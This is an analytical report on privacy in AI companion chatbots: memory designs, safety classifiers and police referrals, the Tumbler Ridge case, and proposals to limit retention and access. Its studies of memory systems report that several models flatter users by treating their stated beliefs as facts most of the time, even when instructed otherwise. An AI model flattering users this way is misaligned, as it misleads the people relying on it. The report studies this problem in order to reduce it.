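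**Sorting memories by subject.** Products often give a model all of a user's memories as one list. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), another model sorted the list under headings such as health, employment and finance, adding new headings where necessary, without deleting or hiding anything. Across seven models, this reduced intrusions from unrelated memories from an average of 56% to about 47%. The models also became slightly better at using relevant memories, with their failure rate falling from 23% to 21%. Sorting therefore didn't reduce useful personalisation in this test, though it required extra computing. Flattery stayed at around 95%. The users had at most 16 memories each, so it is unclear how well headings would work with hundreds.

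A stricter approach hides any memory that does not closely resemble the user's question. Pulipaka and colleagues found that a very strict similarity threshold reduced intrusions from 50% to 0% and flattery from 88% to 14%, but models then failed to make full use of relevant memories in 97% of cases, up from 20%. Having another model choose the relevant memories worked better. Intrusions fell from 50% to 31%, while failures to make full use of relevant memories rose only from 19% to 27%. Flattery again hardly changed.

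**Storing sensitive values apart.** *What to Remember, What to Reveal* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that replaces private values with vaguer versions before it writes a memory, and keeps the exact values in a separate protected store. If a task needs an exact value, the system asks the user for permission and retrieves only that value. If the user refuses, it uses the vaguer version.

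The test used 100 invented users. When a request needed only a user's preferences, such as her taste in food, a model with the full history exposed an exact private value in 16% of its replies, while the new system did so in 0.33%. When a user refused permission, the new system still exposed a value about 1% of the time. It never asked for permission unnecessarily, but it failed to ask in 8% to 16% of the cases where it should have.

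The loss of usefulness depended on the model. When users gave permission, an AI judge compared the system's replies with those of a model that had the full history. Using GPT-5.2, the system completed the task at least as well in 65% of comparisons, but using the smaller Qwen3 14B it did so in only 45%. On personalisation, it matched or beat the full-history model in 79% of comparisons using GPT-5.2 and 72% using Qwen3 14B. It also usually matched or beat three existing memory systems, so adding this protection to a product that already uses memory might reduce its usefulness very little.

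Masking personal details and restoring them with the user's permission works better for email addresses than for intimate disclosures. A system can mask an address and restore it when someone needs to fill in a form. A disclosure such as "I stopped taking my lithium" is harder to make vaguer without losing the information a companion needs. "Takes medication" would be of little use to a companion trying to support the user, and "stopped psychiatric medication" is still health data. A companion would also need the original wording much more often than an office assistant needs an address, so the user might face constant requests for permission.

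Dash and colleagues propose Attribution Shield, a tool that acts before ChatGPT can create a memory. It predicts what a message would reveal about the user and suggests a less personal version. For example, it might suggest replacing "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" with a question about strategies for quitting cannabis. The user still gets advice, but the new wording gives ChatGPT less basis for recording that she uses the drug.

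The researchers tested two versions of the tool on about 36 messages. GPT-4o judged that the new wording revealed less about the user in 94% of cases for the first version and 100% for the second. Two of the researchers judged the reply to be just as useful in 87% and 91% of cases. These results are promising for factual questions, but the sample is very small and the test compared only the immediate replies. If the tool works, ChatGPT will not remember the subject next time, so the user loses all the personalisation that memory would have provided.

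Attribution Shield is also a poor fit for companions. Someone who writes that she is frightened of relapsing may want comfort from a listener who knows her, not a general answer about relapse. The tool also has to process the original message. Its models have 20 to 32 billion parameters, too many for most phones, so in practice another company's server might receive the disclosure instead.

**Limits on secrets pieced together.** Yang and colleagues compared five ways to prevent these disclosures. The table gives the results for A-Mem, the memory system that disclosed the most. Without any of them, A-Mem disclosed the secret in 14% of cases, completed 20% of tasks and declined all or part of the request in 7% of replies.

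| Change | Secrets disclosed | Tasks completed | Requests declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to protect privacy | 13% | 20% | 3% |
| Replace names and identifiers that link entries | 6% | 19% | 14% |
| Mask or generalise all personal values | 0% | 5% | 27% |
| Retrieve only one memory | 0% | 13% | 9% |
| Have a second model edit the reply | 0% | 28% | 8% |

Masking all personal details prevented every disclosure but also removed most of the benefit of memory. Editing the finished reply worked much better. More tasks were completed with editing, but this increase is somewhat misleading because it came mainly from tasks that required the model to leave out unrelated personal details. Editing made no clear difference on tasks judged by their content. The editing model was also given information about what each task permitted, which a real product would have to infer.

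Telling the model to protect privacy had almost no effect on disclosures with A-Mem, but roughly halved them with another memory system. Pulipaka and colleagues got their best results from instructions that warned models not to treat a user's beliefs as facts. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded well to these, but Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick still flattered users most of the time. A law that only required providers to give their models such instructions would therefore have very different effects across products.

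### Which limits cost little

A ban on selling intimate chats or using them for advertising would not reduce personalisation, because a companion can remember the chats without either practice. A ban on using them for training would not affect what a companion remembers either, though it might slow improvements to later models. The tests of memory provide no reason to avoid these restrictions on secondary use.

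Sorting memories and editing outgoing messages also appear to reduce personalisation only slightly, but they protect users only from disclosures in the model's output. The provider still holds the lithium sentence, which hackers could steal and courts could order the provider to hand over. Reducing those risks requires the provider to store less data, or to store it in a form the provider can't read.

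Deleting old transcripts while keeping a short memory might reduce personalisation less than people expect. In the MemJoin tests, A-Mem's selected memories produced replies almost as helpful as those based on complete transcripts, scoring 1.82 against 1.83. If that held for longer relationships, a provider could erase most of what a user had typed and keep a page of facts she had approved. But the tests involved practical tasks, and a list of facts could not replace the transcript for a user who wants her companion to recall exactly what she said on the night her father died.

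Strict limits on the memory itself reduce personalisation much more. A companion that is allowed to retrieve almost nothing, or that sees only masked values, cannot offer much continuity. New York's rule for minors is one of these strict limits when it comes to personal subjects, whatever its safety benefits.

None of these studies tested a time limit on memory, so they cannot show whether people would notice if a companion forgot their disclosures after 30 days, or whether a year would be long enough for most people. Most of the studies also relied on invented users and AI judges, so they provide little evidence about grief, attachment or the relief of not having to explain. A provider could find out by randomly assigning adult volunteers to different retention periods, then comparing how often they had to repeat themselves and how they felt about the companion. It would need to warn them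 first and let them restore their memories at any time, because the Replika episode suggests that some would find the loss distressing.

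## How can a provider watch for danger without keeping everything?

A provider that deletes what users tell a companion after 30 days may miss signs that a user is in danger. Providers cite safety as a reason for keeping data, and some kinds of monitoring do require stored data. But a provider can sometimes notice danger without the transcript, and in the best-known case of a missed warning, the company's staff had already read the chats.

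### From a classifier to a police report

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), classifiers and other automated tools scan what users write and how they behave. When these tools flag a chat, trained staff read it along with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's past behaviour. The staff can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a more detailed investigation.

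The next step depends partly on whom the user might hurt.

| Response | When OpenAI uses it | Who finds out | What they receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis message | The user seems distressed or at risk of self-harm | Only the user | Local helplines, or advice to seek emergency help |
| Alert to a parent | Software and reviewers see possible acute distress in a linked teenager's chats | The parent | What the parent needs to keep the teenager safe, but no access to the chats |
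| Alert to a trusted contact | Reviewers think an adult may be at serious risk of self-harm | One adult the user chose in advance | The general reason for concern, but no transcript |
| Report to police | There is an imminent and credible risk to other people | The police | Not specified |

The trusted contact feature is the newest of these. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the person the user nominates has a week to accept. If the software later detects a serious risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team then reviews the chat and aims to finish in under an hour.

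OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* promises that reviewers will not receive the conversation unless the user has seen this notice. This is more open than most human review, although the notice might make someone in crisis stop typing. The feature only helps people who set it up in advance, and the loneliest users may have nobody to nominate.

All of these responses rely on the software detecting the danger. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block harmful content, usually because a classifier had underestimated how serious it was.

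### Warning signs spread over several chats

Suppose a woman tells her companion on Sunday that she has stopped taking her lithium and can't picture next year. On Wednesday, in a new chat, she asks how to write a simple will. On Friday she asks how to find a good home for her dog. A classifier that processes each chat separately might flag the first but would detect nothing unusual in the other two. Together, the three chats suggest she may be preparing to die.

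They might also mean that she is unhappy and about to move abroad. Combining chats can therefore reveal a danger or cause a false alarm that no single chat would.

OpenAI's safety summaries are meant to make this kind of connection. They show that a provider can keep a safety record separate from the memory it uses for personalisation. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the summaries, and mental health specialists advised OpenAI on when to create one and how long ChatGPT should consider it. In tests where the risk emerged over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI does not give the starting rates. If these are relative increases, 39% could mean a rise from 20% to 28% or from 60% to 83%.

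The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. Factual errors matter because a note might, for example, record a brother's overdose as the user's own and make ChatGPT wary of her ordinary questions about medicines. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries. This is reassuring about most users, but an average would not reveal harm to the few with a wrong note.

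These users would also find it hard to correct the error. OpenAI's memory help page explains how to review and edit memories but describes no such control for safety summaries. Even with memory off, ChatGPT can still use safety information in rare, high-risk situations. This is defensible because a user in crisis might switch memory off, but it means nobody can opt out of the safety record.

OpenAI is extending the approach to violence. In October 2026 it announced that when a user's recent chats showed warning signs, ChatGPT would be more cautious about sharing information that could be misused, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Anthropic's long-lived classifier scores are another safety record separate from memory, though Anthropic says it keeps them to monitor the classifiers.

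### How many alarms would be false

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. Its sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of everyone else whom it does not flag. Suppose 0.15% of a million users are at risk of suicide, and the classifier has 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
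|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 1,425 | 75 | 1,500 |
| Not at risk | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,410 | 988,590 | 1,000,000 |

If $p$ is the share of users at risk, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{sp}{sp + (1-c)(1-p)} = \frac{0.95 \times 0.0015}{0.95 \times 0.0015 + 0.01 \times 0.9985} \approx 12.5\%$$

So only about one flag in eight is correct. The classifier wrongly flags just 1% of people who are not at risk, but those people outnumber the people at risk by more than 600 to one.

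The accuracy figures are assumptions, and probably generous. The 0.15% matches an estimate in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) of the share of users active in a given week whose conversations include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. This only approximates the share at risk, because some people in danger never mention it and others write about a plan they will not act on.

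Human review can remove many false alarms. If reviewers confirmed 95% of the correct flags and dismissed 90% of the wrong ones, about 1,350 correct flags and 1,000 wrong ones would remain, so 58% of the remaining flags would be correct. But reviewers would have to read more than 11,000 people's chats. For a service with 500 million weekly users, the same rates would produce 5.7 million flags a week. A company that size would have to flag only the most obvious cases or have another model sort the flags first, and either would miss more people in danger.

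The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the provider does after a flag. If ChatGPT shows a helpline number to 9,985 people who don't need it, most will ignore it, but sending police to their homes would do serious harm.

Planned attacks are also much rarer than suicidal thoughts. If one user in a million were planning an attack, a classifier with the same accuracy would produce about 10,000 false flags for each correct one. No provider could responsibly report people to the police based on such a flag alone.

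### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before taking her own life, as DW reported.

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account. Staff considered referring it to the police but decided that it did not show "credible and imminent planning". When the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

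What happened inside OpenAI in June 2025 is in dispute. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by a law firm with an interest in suing OpenAI, relays a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the police. According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), lawsuits over the shooting claim that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat of gun violence and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the team responsible for public relations and policy overruled them.

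British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Outsiders can't easily judge this claim, or whether OpenAI applied its own threshold properly, because they haven't seen the chats. The province's attorney general said the company had refused to share the chats with her government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Mother Jones published an account of what it says were the conversations but did not disclose its sources (The Canadian Press, 2026, *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats*).

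Keeping more data would not have changed the decision in June 2025, because OpenAI's staff already had the chats, but keeping some might have helped later. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria for police referrals over the previous several months, and that it would have reported the account under the new criteria. OpenAI apparently did not recheck accounts it had already banned. If it had kept the flagged chats and reviewed them again when the criteria changed, it might have contacted the police before February.

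The second account is a separate problem. To recognise a banned user who comes back, a provider has to keep the reason for the ban and something that identifies her, such as a phone number, but it does not need her transcripts.

Sam Altman apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". OpenAI's new criteria allow for the possibility that someone may be dangerous even if they haven't told ChatGPT the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help the company assess difficult cases. It also promised Canada a direct point of contact for the police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds its software uses.

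OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company did not publish an earlier figure or disclose how many referrals led to an arrest, so it is impossible to tell whether the new referral threshold is too high or too low. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including referral counts by country.

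In June, Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, which would require AI companies to have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, argues that the gap between OpenAI's promises and its plans for carrying them out shows why the duties should be enforceable. CIPPIC also mentions a reported proposal to have Canadian experts assess flagged chats and decide whether to tell the police. That would take the decision away from a company worried about its reputation, but more outsiders would read people's chats.

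### Should providers report more people?

The case for wider reporting is that a missed attack is much worse than an unnecessary police visit. Police may also know things that a provider does not, such as whether the user owns guns or has threatened someone before. A report lets them combine that knowledge with what the user typed.

In many US states, *Tarasoff* and similar rules require therapists to protect potential victims. A therapist has usually met the patient and can ask what they meant, but an OpenAI reviewer has only a stranger's text, which might be a plan, a fantasy or part of a novel.

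A report can have serious consequences before anyone establishes the truth. Rijo describes how police in Brazil arrested a farmer after OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to the Brazilian government. The farmer had allegedly spent two months telling ChatGPT how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. He spent 54 days in custody, and his release conditions include an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. The report may have saved the boy's life. But the farmer's lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI supplied only his client's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. If so, the investigators could not tell whether the chatbot had introduced some of the ideas.

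Wider reporting could also deter people from seeking help. Justice Clark made this objection to the ruling in *Tarasoff*, and it may apply more strongly to companions, since many people confide in them because they do not expect a machine to judge or report them. There is little direct evidence of this effect. A few people interviewed by Taheri and colleagues held back because of the company behind the chatbot, but we cannot tell from them how many others would hold back if they expected to be reported to the police.

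Even a modest deterrent effect would matter. If one in ten of the 1,500 people at risk in the example stopped mentioning suicide, the classifier would find about 140 fewer, almost twice the 75 it already missed. Those who stopped would not see a helpline number either, because ChatGPT would have no reason to show it.

This objection is stronger for suicide than for violence. Monitoring is supposed to protect a suicidal user, so it defeats its purpose if it frightens her into silence. A potential murder victim gains nothing from the user's privacy. OpenAI's policy reflects this difference by mentioning reports to the police only for threats to other people.

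OpenAI's new criteria for reporting violence make its decisions harder to predict. A rule that required a named target and a date would let users know roughly what the company would report, but it would miss attackers who never mention either. A more flexible rule can catch them, but someone who has violent thoughts and doesn't want to act on them can't tell whether it is safe to discuss them. The Supreme Court worried about this kind of uncertainty in *Jaffee*.

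### Ways to keep less

A provider can run a classifier on each message as it arrives without storing anything extra. The provider needs a record only to connect one conversation with another, let a person review a case, or check later whether the system worked. Four designs would reduce what it keeps.

| Design | What the provider keeps | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived flags | A dated note that expires | Danger that returns or develops after the note has lapsed |
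| Scores without transcripts | A number and a date | The meaning of the words, including evidence that the score was wrong |
| Aggregate analysis | Totals for all users | Every individual in danger |
| Detection on the device | Nothing, unless the device sends an alert | Chats on other devices, and cases that need a better model or a human reviewer |

**Short-lived flags** limit how long a mistake can affect someone. Suppose the classifier runs every week, wrongly flags 1% of users each time, and makes its mistakes independently. About 4% of users would have a false flag at any time if the provider kept each flag for four weeks, and about 41% would if it kept them for a year. In practice, the same people, such as nurses who ask about overdoses, would trigger false alarms repeatedly. The share of users with false flags would therefore be lower, but some users would build up long, misleading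 records.

A short limit would not have helped in the Tumbler Ridge case, where eight months passed between the ban and the attack. A provider could restart the retention period whenever a new warning sign appears. The record would then last as long as the danger seemed to continue, though it would still lapse if the user stopped writing about her plans or moved to another app.

**Scores without transcripts** reveal less in a breach, but "suicide risk 0.9" next to someone's name is still very sensitive, and another company could obtain it by buying the provider. Scores are also hard to challenge. A novelist whose chapter about a shooting produced a high score could not prove it was fiction if the provider had kept only the score. The Brazilian lawyer's complaint suggests that even half a conversation may be too little for a fair defence. Scores also become harder to interpret over time, because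 a new version of the classifier may rate the same words differently.

**Aggregate analysis** counts cases without recording whose they are. OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% is one example. Such totals can show that a new model is handling suicidal users badly, or that a classifier has started to flag far more people than before. The provider can publish them, and if it adds them up promptly, it can delete the individual results. They can replace long-term records kept for research, but not an alarm system, because they can't help an individual user in a crisis.

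Detecting danger on the user's own device protects privacy best. A small model on her phone could scan her chats for dangerous patterns and display a helpline number without notifying the provider. It could also check months of conversation that the provider had already erased from its servers.

But a model small enough for a phone would probably be less accurate. If its specificity were 97% instead of 99%, only about one flag in 22 would be right. That might be good enough for showing a helpline message, but not for texting the user's mother, since no reviewer would have checked the flag first. The user could delete the app or switch phones, and an abusive partner with access to her phone might find the warnings. A user planning an attack could turn the detection off, so this design is much better suited to preventing suicide than preventing violence.

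A provider could combine several of these designs. Software could warn the user immediately and hold the flagged chat until a reviewer had read it. If the reviewer dismissed the flag, the provider would erase the flag and any copy of the chat made for the review. In the earlier example, this would remove about 9,000 of the 9,985 false flags each week. If the reviewer confirmed the flag, the provider would keep a short dated note and the relevant passage, including the chatbot's replies, in a separate store that its advertising and training systems could not read.

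The user should normally be able to see and dispute a confirmed note about suicide. A provider might reasonably delay access to a note about a threat to someone else, because telling a potential attacker about the record could put the victim in danger. Some laws would also limit how soon a provider could erase these records, as California's SB 1119 will for some children's conversations about self-harm.

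## What limits on retention, access and reuse should apply?

Most of the data a companion provider holds about a user is unrelated to danger, so safety cannot justify keeping all of it. Lawyers, regulators, consumer groups and some providers have proposed limits on the rest. Their proposals differ mainly in whether they protect the user through her own choices, a legal duty on the provider, or hardware that the provider cannot see into.

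### The main proposals

Much existing law relies on notice and consent, and Christakis would strengthen both. A chatbot would warn users in the interface that people may read some chats and, where feasible, would notify a user when her conversation went to a reviewer. It would also tell her when it shared data with another service and let her stop the sharing. She would have separate controls for training, analytics and safety, so giving a reply a thumbs-up could not override her refusal to allow training. She could also keep her full chat history without agreeing to training or longer retention.

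These changes would fix specific faults at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, but they depend on people reading a notice and believing it over the character they are talking to. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026), a report for two consumer groups, quotes a chatbot therapist's assurances, including "You can trust me" and "I've lived pieces of this too".

The GDPR's data minimisation requirement puts the burden on the provider, which may collect and keep only the data its purpose needs. California's June 2026 draft of SB 1119 turned this principle into a 48-hour limit for children's chats. Minimisation works well for a shop that needs an address until the parcel arrives, but the provider of a companion sold on its memory can claim to need nearly everything. Providers also keep expanding what their products remember. In 2026, OpenAI announced an optional feature that lets ChatGPT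 keep a record of the apps and websites a person uses, according to Axios.

Other proposals would impose duties that apply whatever the user has agreed to. Jennifer King pointed out in testimony to Congress, cited by Christakis, that general chatbots have no fiduciary or professional responsibility to put users' well-being above their business model. The law professor Jack Balkin has argued for treating companies that hold such data as "information fiduciaries". Neil Richards, the ombudsman in the 23andMe case, and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed a duty of loyalty. Under that duty, a company could not have its companion bring up a user's dread of being alone when she tried to cancel her subscription.

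A duty of loyalty would work only if courts could tell when a company had put its own interests first. Lina Khan and David Pozen have also objected that directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, whose profits may depend on the practices the duty would restrict. Professional secrecy would be easier to enforce, since a court can establish whether someone disclosed a chat. But it would mainly restrict disclosure to outsiders, so a provider could still use the chat to select its own ads.

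Chesterman (2026), in *AI companions are coming. Privacy rules are not ready*, argues that rules on data collection do not cover what a system infers. A companion can infer that a user is lonely from her tone and the subjects she returns to, even if she never says so. He calls for "inference protection", in which regulators would ask whether a company drew sensitive inferences, whether it needed them, and whether it used them to shape the user's behaviour.

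A limit on inferences would cover loneliness, which the GDPR's list of special categories may not. Enforcing it would require a regulator to find the inference. That is feasible for a derived profile, because the provider stores it. It is much harder when the model infers sadness and adjusts the tone of its reply, because the system may keep no separate record of the inference. The limit would therefore work best against stored profiles and ad targeting.

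Technical constraints differ from all of these because the user does not have to rely on the provider to obey a rule. If the provider cannot read a chat, its staff cannot browse it and its advertising system cannot use it. This protection depends on the technology working and on someone independent being able to check it.

### Sealed Mode

Christakis combines several of these ideas in Sealed Mode, a separate part of a chatbot for conversations that would do unusual harm if they were disclosed, such as those about health.

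| Component | What the provider would do | What happens to "I stopped taking my lithium" |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled entry point | Offer a "Health & Wellbeing" mode and explain what it keeps, for how long and who has access | It gets protection only if she types it there |
| Training | Keep sealed chats out of training, with narrow safety exceptions | It normally stays out of training sets |
| Health profile | With her explicit permission, remember conditions, medicines and allergies within this mode only | The mode can recall it, but a chat about a job application cannot |
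| Advertising | Show no ads, and use nothing from the mode to select ads elsewhere | It cannot affect tomorrow's ads |
| Retention | Delete chats quickly by default, after a short period for security checks | The transcript goes, but a profile entry can stay until she deletes it |
| Human review | End random sampling and let staff read a chat only under strict criteria | Nobody reads it unless it triggers a serious alert |
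| Staff access | Grant access only when a task needs it, log each use and have outsiders review the logs | An employee who opened it would leave a trace |
| Encryption | Store chats separately in encrypted form and, where feasible, process them out of the staff's sight | A thief might get only unreadable text |

The mode would refuse or redirect requests unrelated to health, so that people could not easily use it to hide abuse. It could still run automated checks for imminent self-harm and pass the most serious cases to a person. Christakis leaves open whether companies should vouch for their own systems, follow a technical standard or obtain certification from a regulator, but he insists on some form of independent verification. He does not specify how many days data may be retained.

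Sealed Mode suits someone asking about her medication better than someone talking to a companion. A companion's user might begin by complaining about her manager, mention in passing that she takes lithium and end with a recipe, and she is unlikely to switch modes partway through. The companion would need to seal all of their conversations. But then the provider could no longer limit misuse by restricting which subjects can be sealed, which is a large part of Christakis's answer to concerns about abuse.

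### What private computing hides from the provider

In the second part of his study, Christakis describes Meta's Incognito Chat as the first mass-market example of confidentiality by design. Such systems rely on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a server that keeps out even the people who run it. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, explains the basic process:

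1. The server's hardware signs a certificate that identifies the code it is running.
2. The user's app checks the certificate before it sends anything.
3. The app encrypts the message so that only the code inside the protected environment can read it.
4. Auditors can later compare the certificates with the published code.

Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* says that even Meta cannot read an Incognito chat and that the messages disappear by default. WhatsApp can still see that someone has used the feature, according to ChatAI's *WhatsApp’s New Incognito Chat Lets Users Talk to AI Privately* (2026).

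Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for the user's device. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists five requirements for the system. The server must keep nothing after it answers, and the technology itself must enforce the privacy guarantees. Staff must have no privileged access to the running system, and an attacker must not be able to single out one user. Outside researchers must be able to verify these claims. Apple is now extending the system to Google's data centres while keeping control of the software.

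A companion can remember past conversations even if its server retains nothing, because the user can hold the memory herself. TechYes reports that Apple's new Siri app keeps conversation logs only on the user's devices and in her end-to-end encrypted iCloud account. Proton's *Lumo* describes a chatbot whose saved conversations only the user's device can decode. A companion app could select the relevant passages from such a log and send them with each new message.

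Business customers are getting some of these protections before most consumers. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026) that OpenAI began its first tests of private inference with a few customers in November. Anthropic has announced a service that keeps a business's data in that business's own cloud account, encrypted with the business's own keys.

At the start of the year's debate over business data, Anthropic required business users of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days' retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) presents an alternative called Private Safety Processing. Automated systems look for dangerous patterns across a customer's conversations, and OpenAI's staff see only the type of alert and its severity.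 The customer can investigate the details and choose whether to share them.

None of these systems is foolproof. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports several flaws that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. Meta fixed them. Miller describes recent security failures at smaller providers, including a breached server running with its protections bypassed. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) question whether protected servers solve the problem, though they are less concerned about AI that runs entirely on the user's device. Private computing still protects users better than an ordinary chat log, which staff can read without breaking in.

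### The range of possible limits

Proposals for safety flags also have to specify when a provider may tell the police. NYU Center on Tech Policy's *Between 998 and 911* proposes that a person review each case and refer only credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence. Providers would have to publish and follow a referral policy but would have no general duty to monitor users.

Each cell below gives the strictest serious proposal or existing rule first and the loosest second.

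| Copy | Retention | Who may have access | Permitted secondary uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | Meta saves no Incognito chats; Christakis would let users keep their full history of ordinary chats | Only the user, under Meta's design; also reviewers, with a clear warning, under Christakis's rules for ordinary chats | Narrow safety exceptions in Christakis's Sealed Mode; sale and advertising unless the user opts out, under California's general privacy law |
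| Saved memories | New York bars a companion from using minors' personal disclosures after 12 hours; Christakis would keep a health profile until the user deletes it | Only the sealed mode, under Christakis's plan; any staff whose work requires it, under the GDPR | None outside the sealed mode, for Christakis; ad selection unless the user turns it off, under OpenAI's US rules |
| Derived profiles | Chesterman would question any sensitive inference the service did not need; the GDPR allows storage while the purpose lasts | The user and the sealed mode, on the model of Christakis's health profile; the provider, with a copy for the user on request, under the GDPR | No shaping of behaviour, if regulators turned Chesterman's question into a ban; most disclosed uses until the user limits them, in California |
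| Safety flags | A short period, for Christakis; up to seven years for Anthropic's scores | Staff see only type and severity in OpenAI's business system; outside experts would assess flagged chats under a plan reported in Canada | Referral only of imminent threats, for NYU Center on Tech Policy; also improvement of safety systems, at Anthropic |
| Training copies | None in Christakis's Sealed Mode; up to five years at Anthropic if the user allows training | Nobody, if no copy exists, as in Christakis's plan; outside reviewers, once Google has unlinked the account | None in Christakis's Sealed Mode; training unless the person objects, under the EU member states' position |

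Strict limits are easiest to defend for secondary uses, because these add almost nothing to personalisation. A ban on selling intimate disclosures or using them for ads should cover memories and derived profiles as well as the original chats, and should count disclosures about grief and loneliness as intimate.

Whether to allow training on intimate disclosures is harder to decide, because a model that has never learned from conversations about grief may respond to them badly. Providers could ask adult volunteers for an authorisation like the one for psychotherapy notes, which would supply some examples without using every user's conversations.

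A single retention limit for all adults makes less sense for chat logs and memories. Users should choose how long these are kept, and the provider should no longer be able to read them. If the provider can still read the logs, a short default period that users could extend is safer. Safety flags need a fixed limit because the user cannot be the only person who decides whether they exist.

### Three test cases

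A widow has talked to the same AI companion every night in the year since her husband died, and she wants to keep every word. Notice and consent would let her do so, but might also allow the chats to be used for training and ads. A strict deletion rule would destroy the record. Sealed Mode, as Christakis describes it, would also delete the transcripts by default, though it would remember her medicines.

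An encrypted log that only the user can open would serve her best. She could keep it for life, and a company that bought the provider could not read it. But if she lost her key, the provider could not restore the log. She might also lose the companion if the provider closed, because the log does not include the model.

One delete command should remove every copy of a disclosure that the provider can still link to the user, apart from a narrow safety record. For example, a man might tell his AI companion that he faked a burglary to claim on his insurance, then delete the chat the next morning. If investigators obtained a warrant for his account eight months later, a provider that had erased every copy within 30 days would have nothing to hand over. But the confession might have survived in a saved memory, or in a chat log preserved under a litigation hold in somebody else's lawsuit.

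Legislators could also bar litigation holds on the chats of people unconnected to the lawsuit. A legal privilege for conversations with AI could keep a user's confessions out of evidence, but it would not stop the provider from storing them.

If he had used Incognito Chat, Meta should never have had a stored copy to preserve. The ACLU, a US civil liberties group, warns that someone could force Meta to extract a key from its hardware and use it to impersonate a protected server. That could expose future messages, but not recover a conversation that no longer exists. The investigators would lose evidence, as they would if he had burned a diary, but they could still search his phone and examine the insurance claim. If he deleted the chat because he expected an investigation, he may have committed another offence.

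A teenager at risk of suicide may show signs of it in separate chats. For example, a 15-year-old might write on Monday that he has been wondering about death, then say in a new chat on Thursday that his sister can have his guitar. Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* describes a test in which a model mistook a similar statement about death for a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources.

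Incognito Chat would leave no history to connect the two messages, and New York's memory rule might stop the companion from using Monday's message. ITIF, a think tank that warns against rushing to regulate, recommends child flags and parental controls in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026). A flag identifying him as a child could turn on a separate safety note that lasts a few weeks, while general memory stays off.

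The chatbot could show him a helpline at once. A reviewer should read the relevant passages before anyone alerts his parents, and the alert should describe the concern without including the transcript. If he had written that his father was hurting him, the alert would have to go to someone else. Apps should not offer a mode that keeps no record to users they know are children unless the device itself can make these checks.

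### Objections and replies

These limits can cost companies money, because ads pay for free accounts and protected servers are expensive to build. Christakis accepts that his proposals may affect cost, speed, features or model quality. A small company may also build a protected system badly, as Miller's examples suggest.

Limits on secondary use need much less engineering. OpenAI already keeps ads out of conversations about grief and loneliness, so a rule against using those conversations to choose ads shown elsewhere would remove only part of its advertising income. A small provider that cannot afford private computing can still delete old chats and restrict staff access. Lawmakers could start by requiring the largest companies to offer a private mode with user-held memory, since several have already built most of the parts.

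A ban on secondary use would reduce user autonomy, since some adults would happily trade their chats for a free service and may understand that choice well. This loss is real, but their chats also contain other people's secrets, such as Daniel's HIV diagnosis, and most users cannot judge how useful their chats might be to an advertiser or for a future model. The autonomy objection is stronger against limits on retention, so an adult should be free to keep a private record indefinitely.

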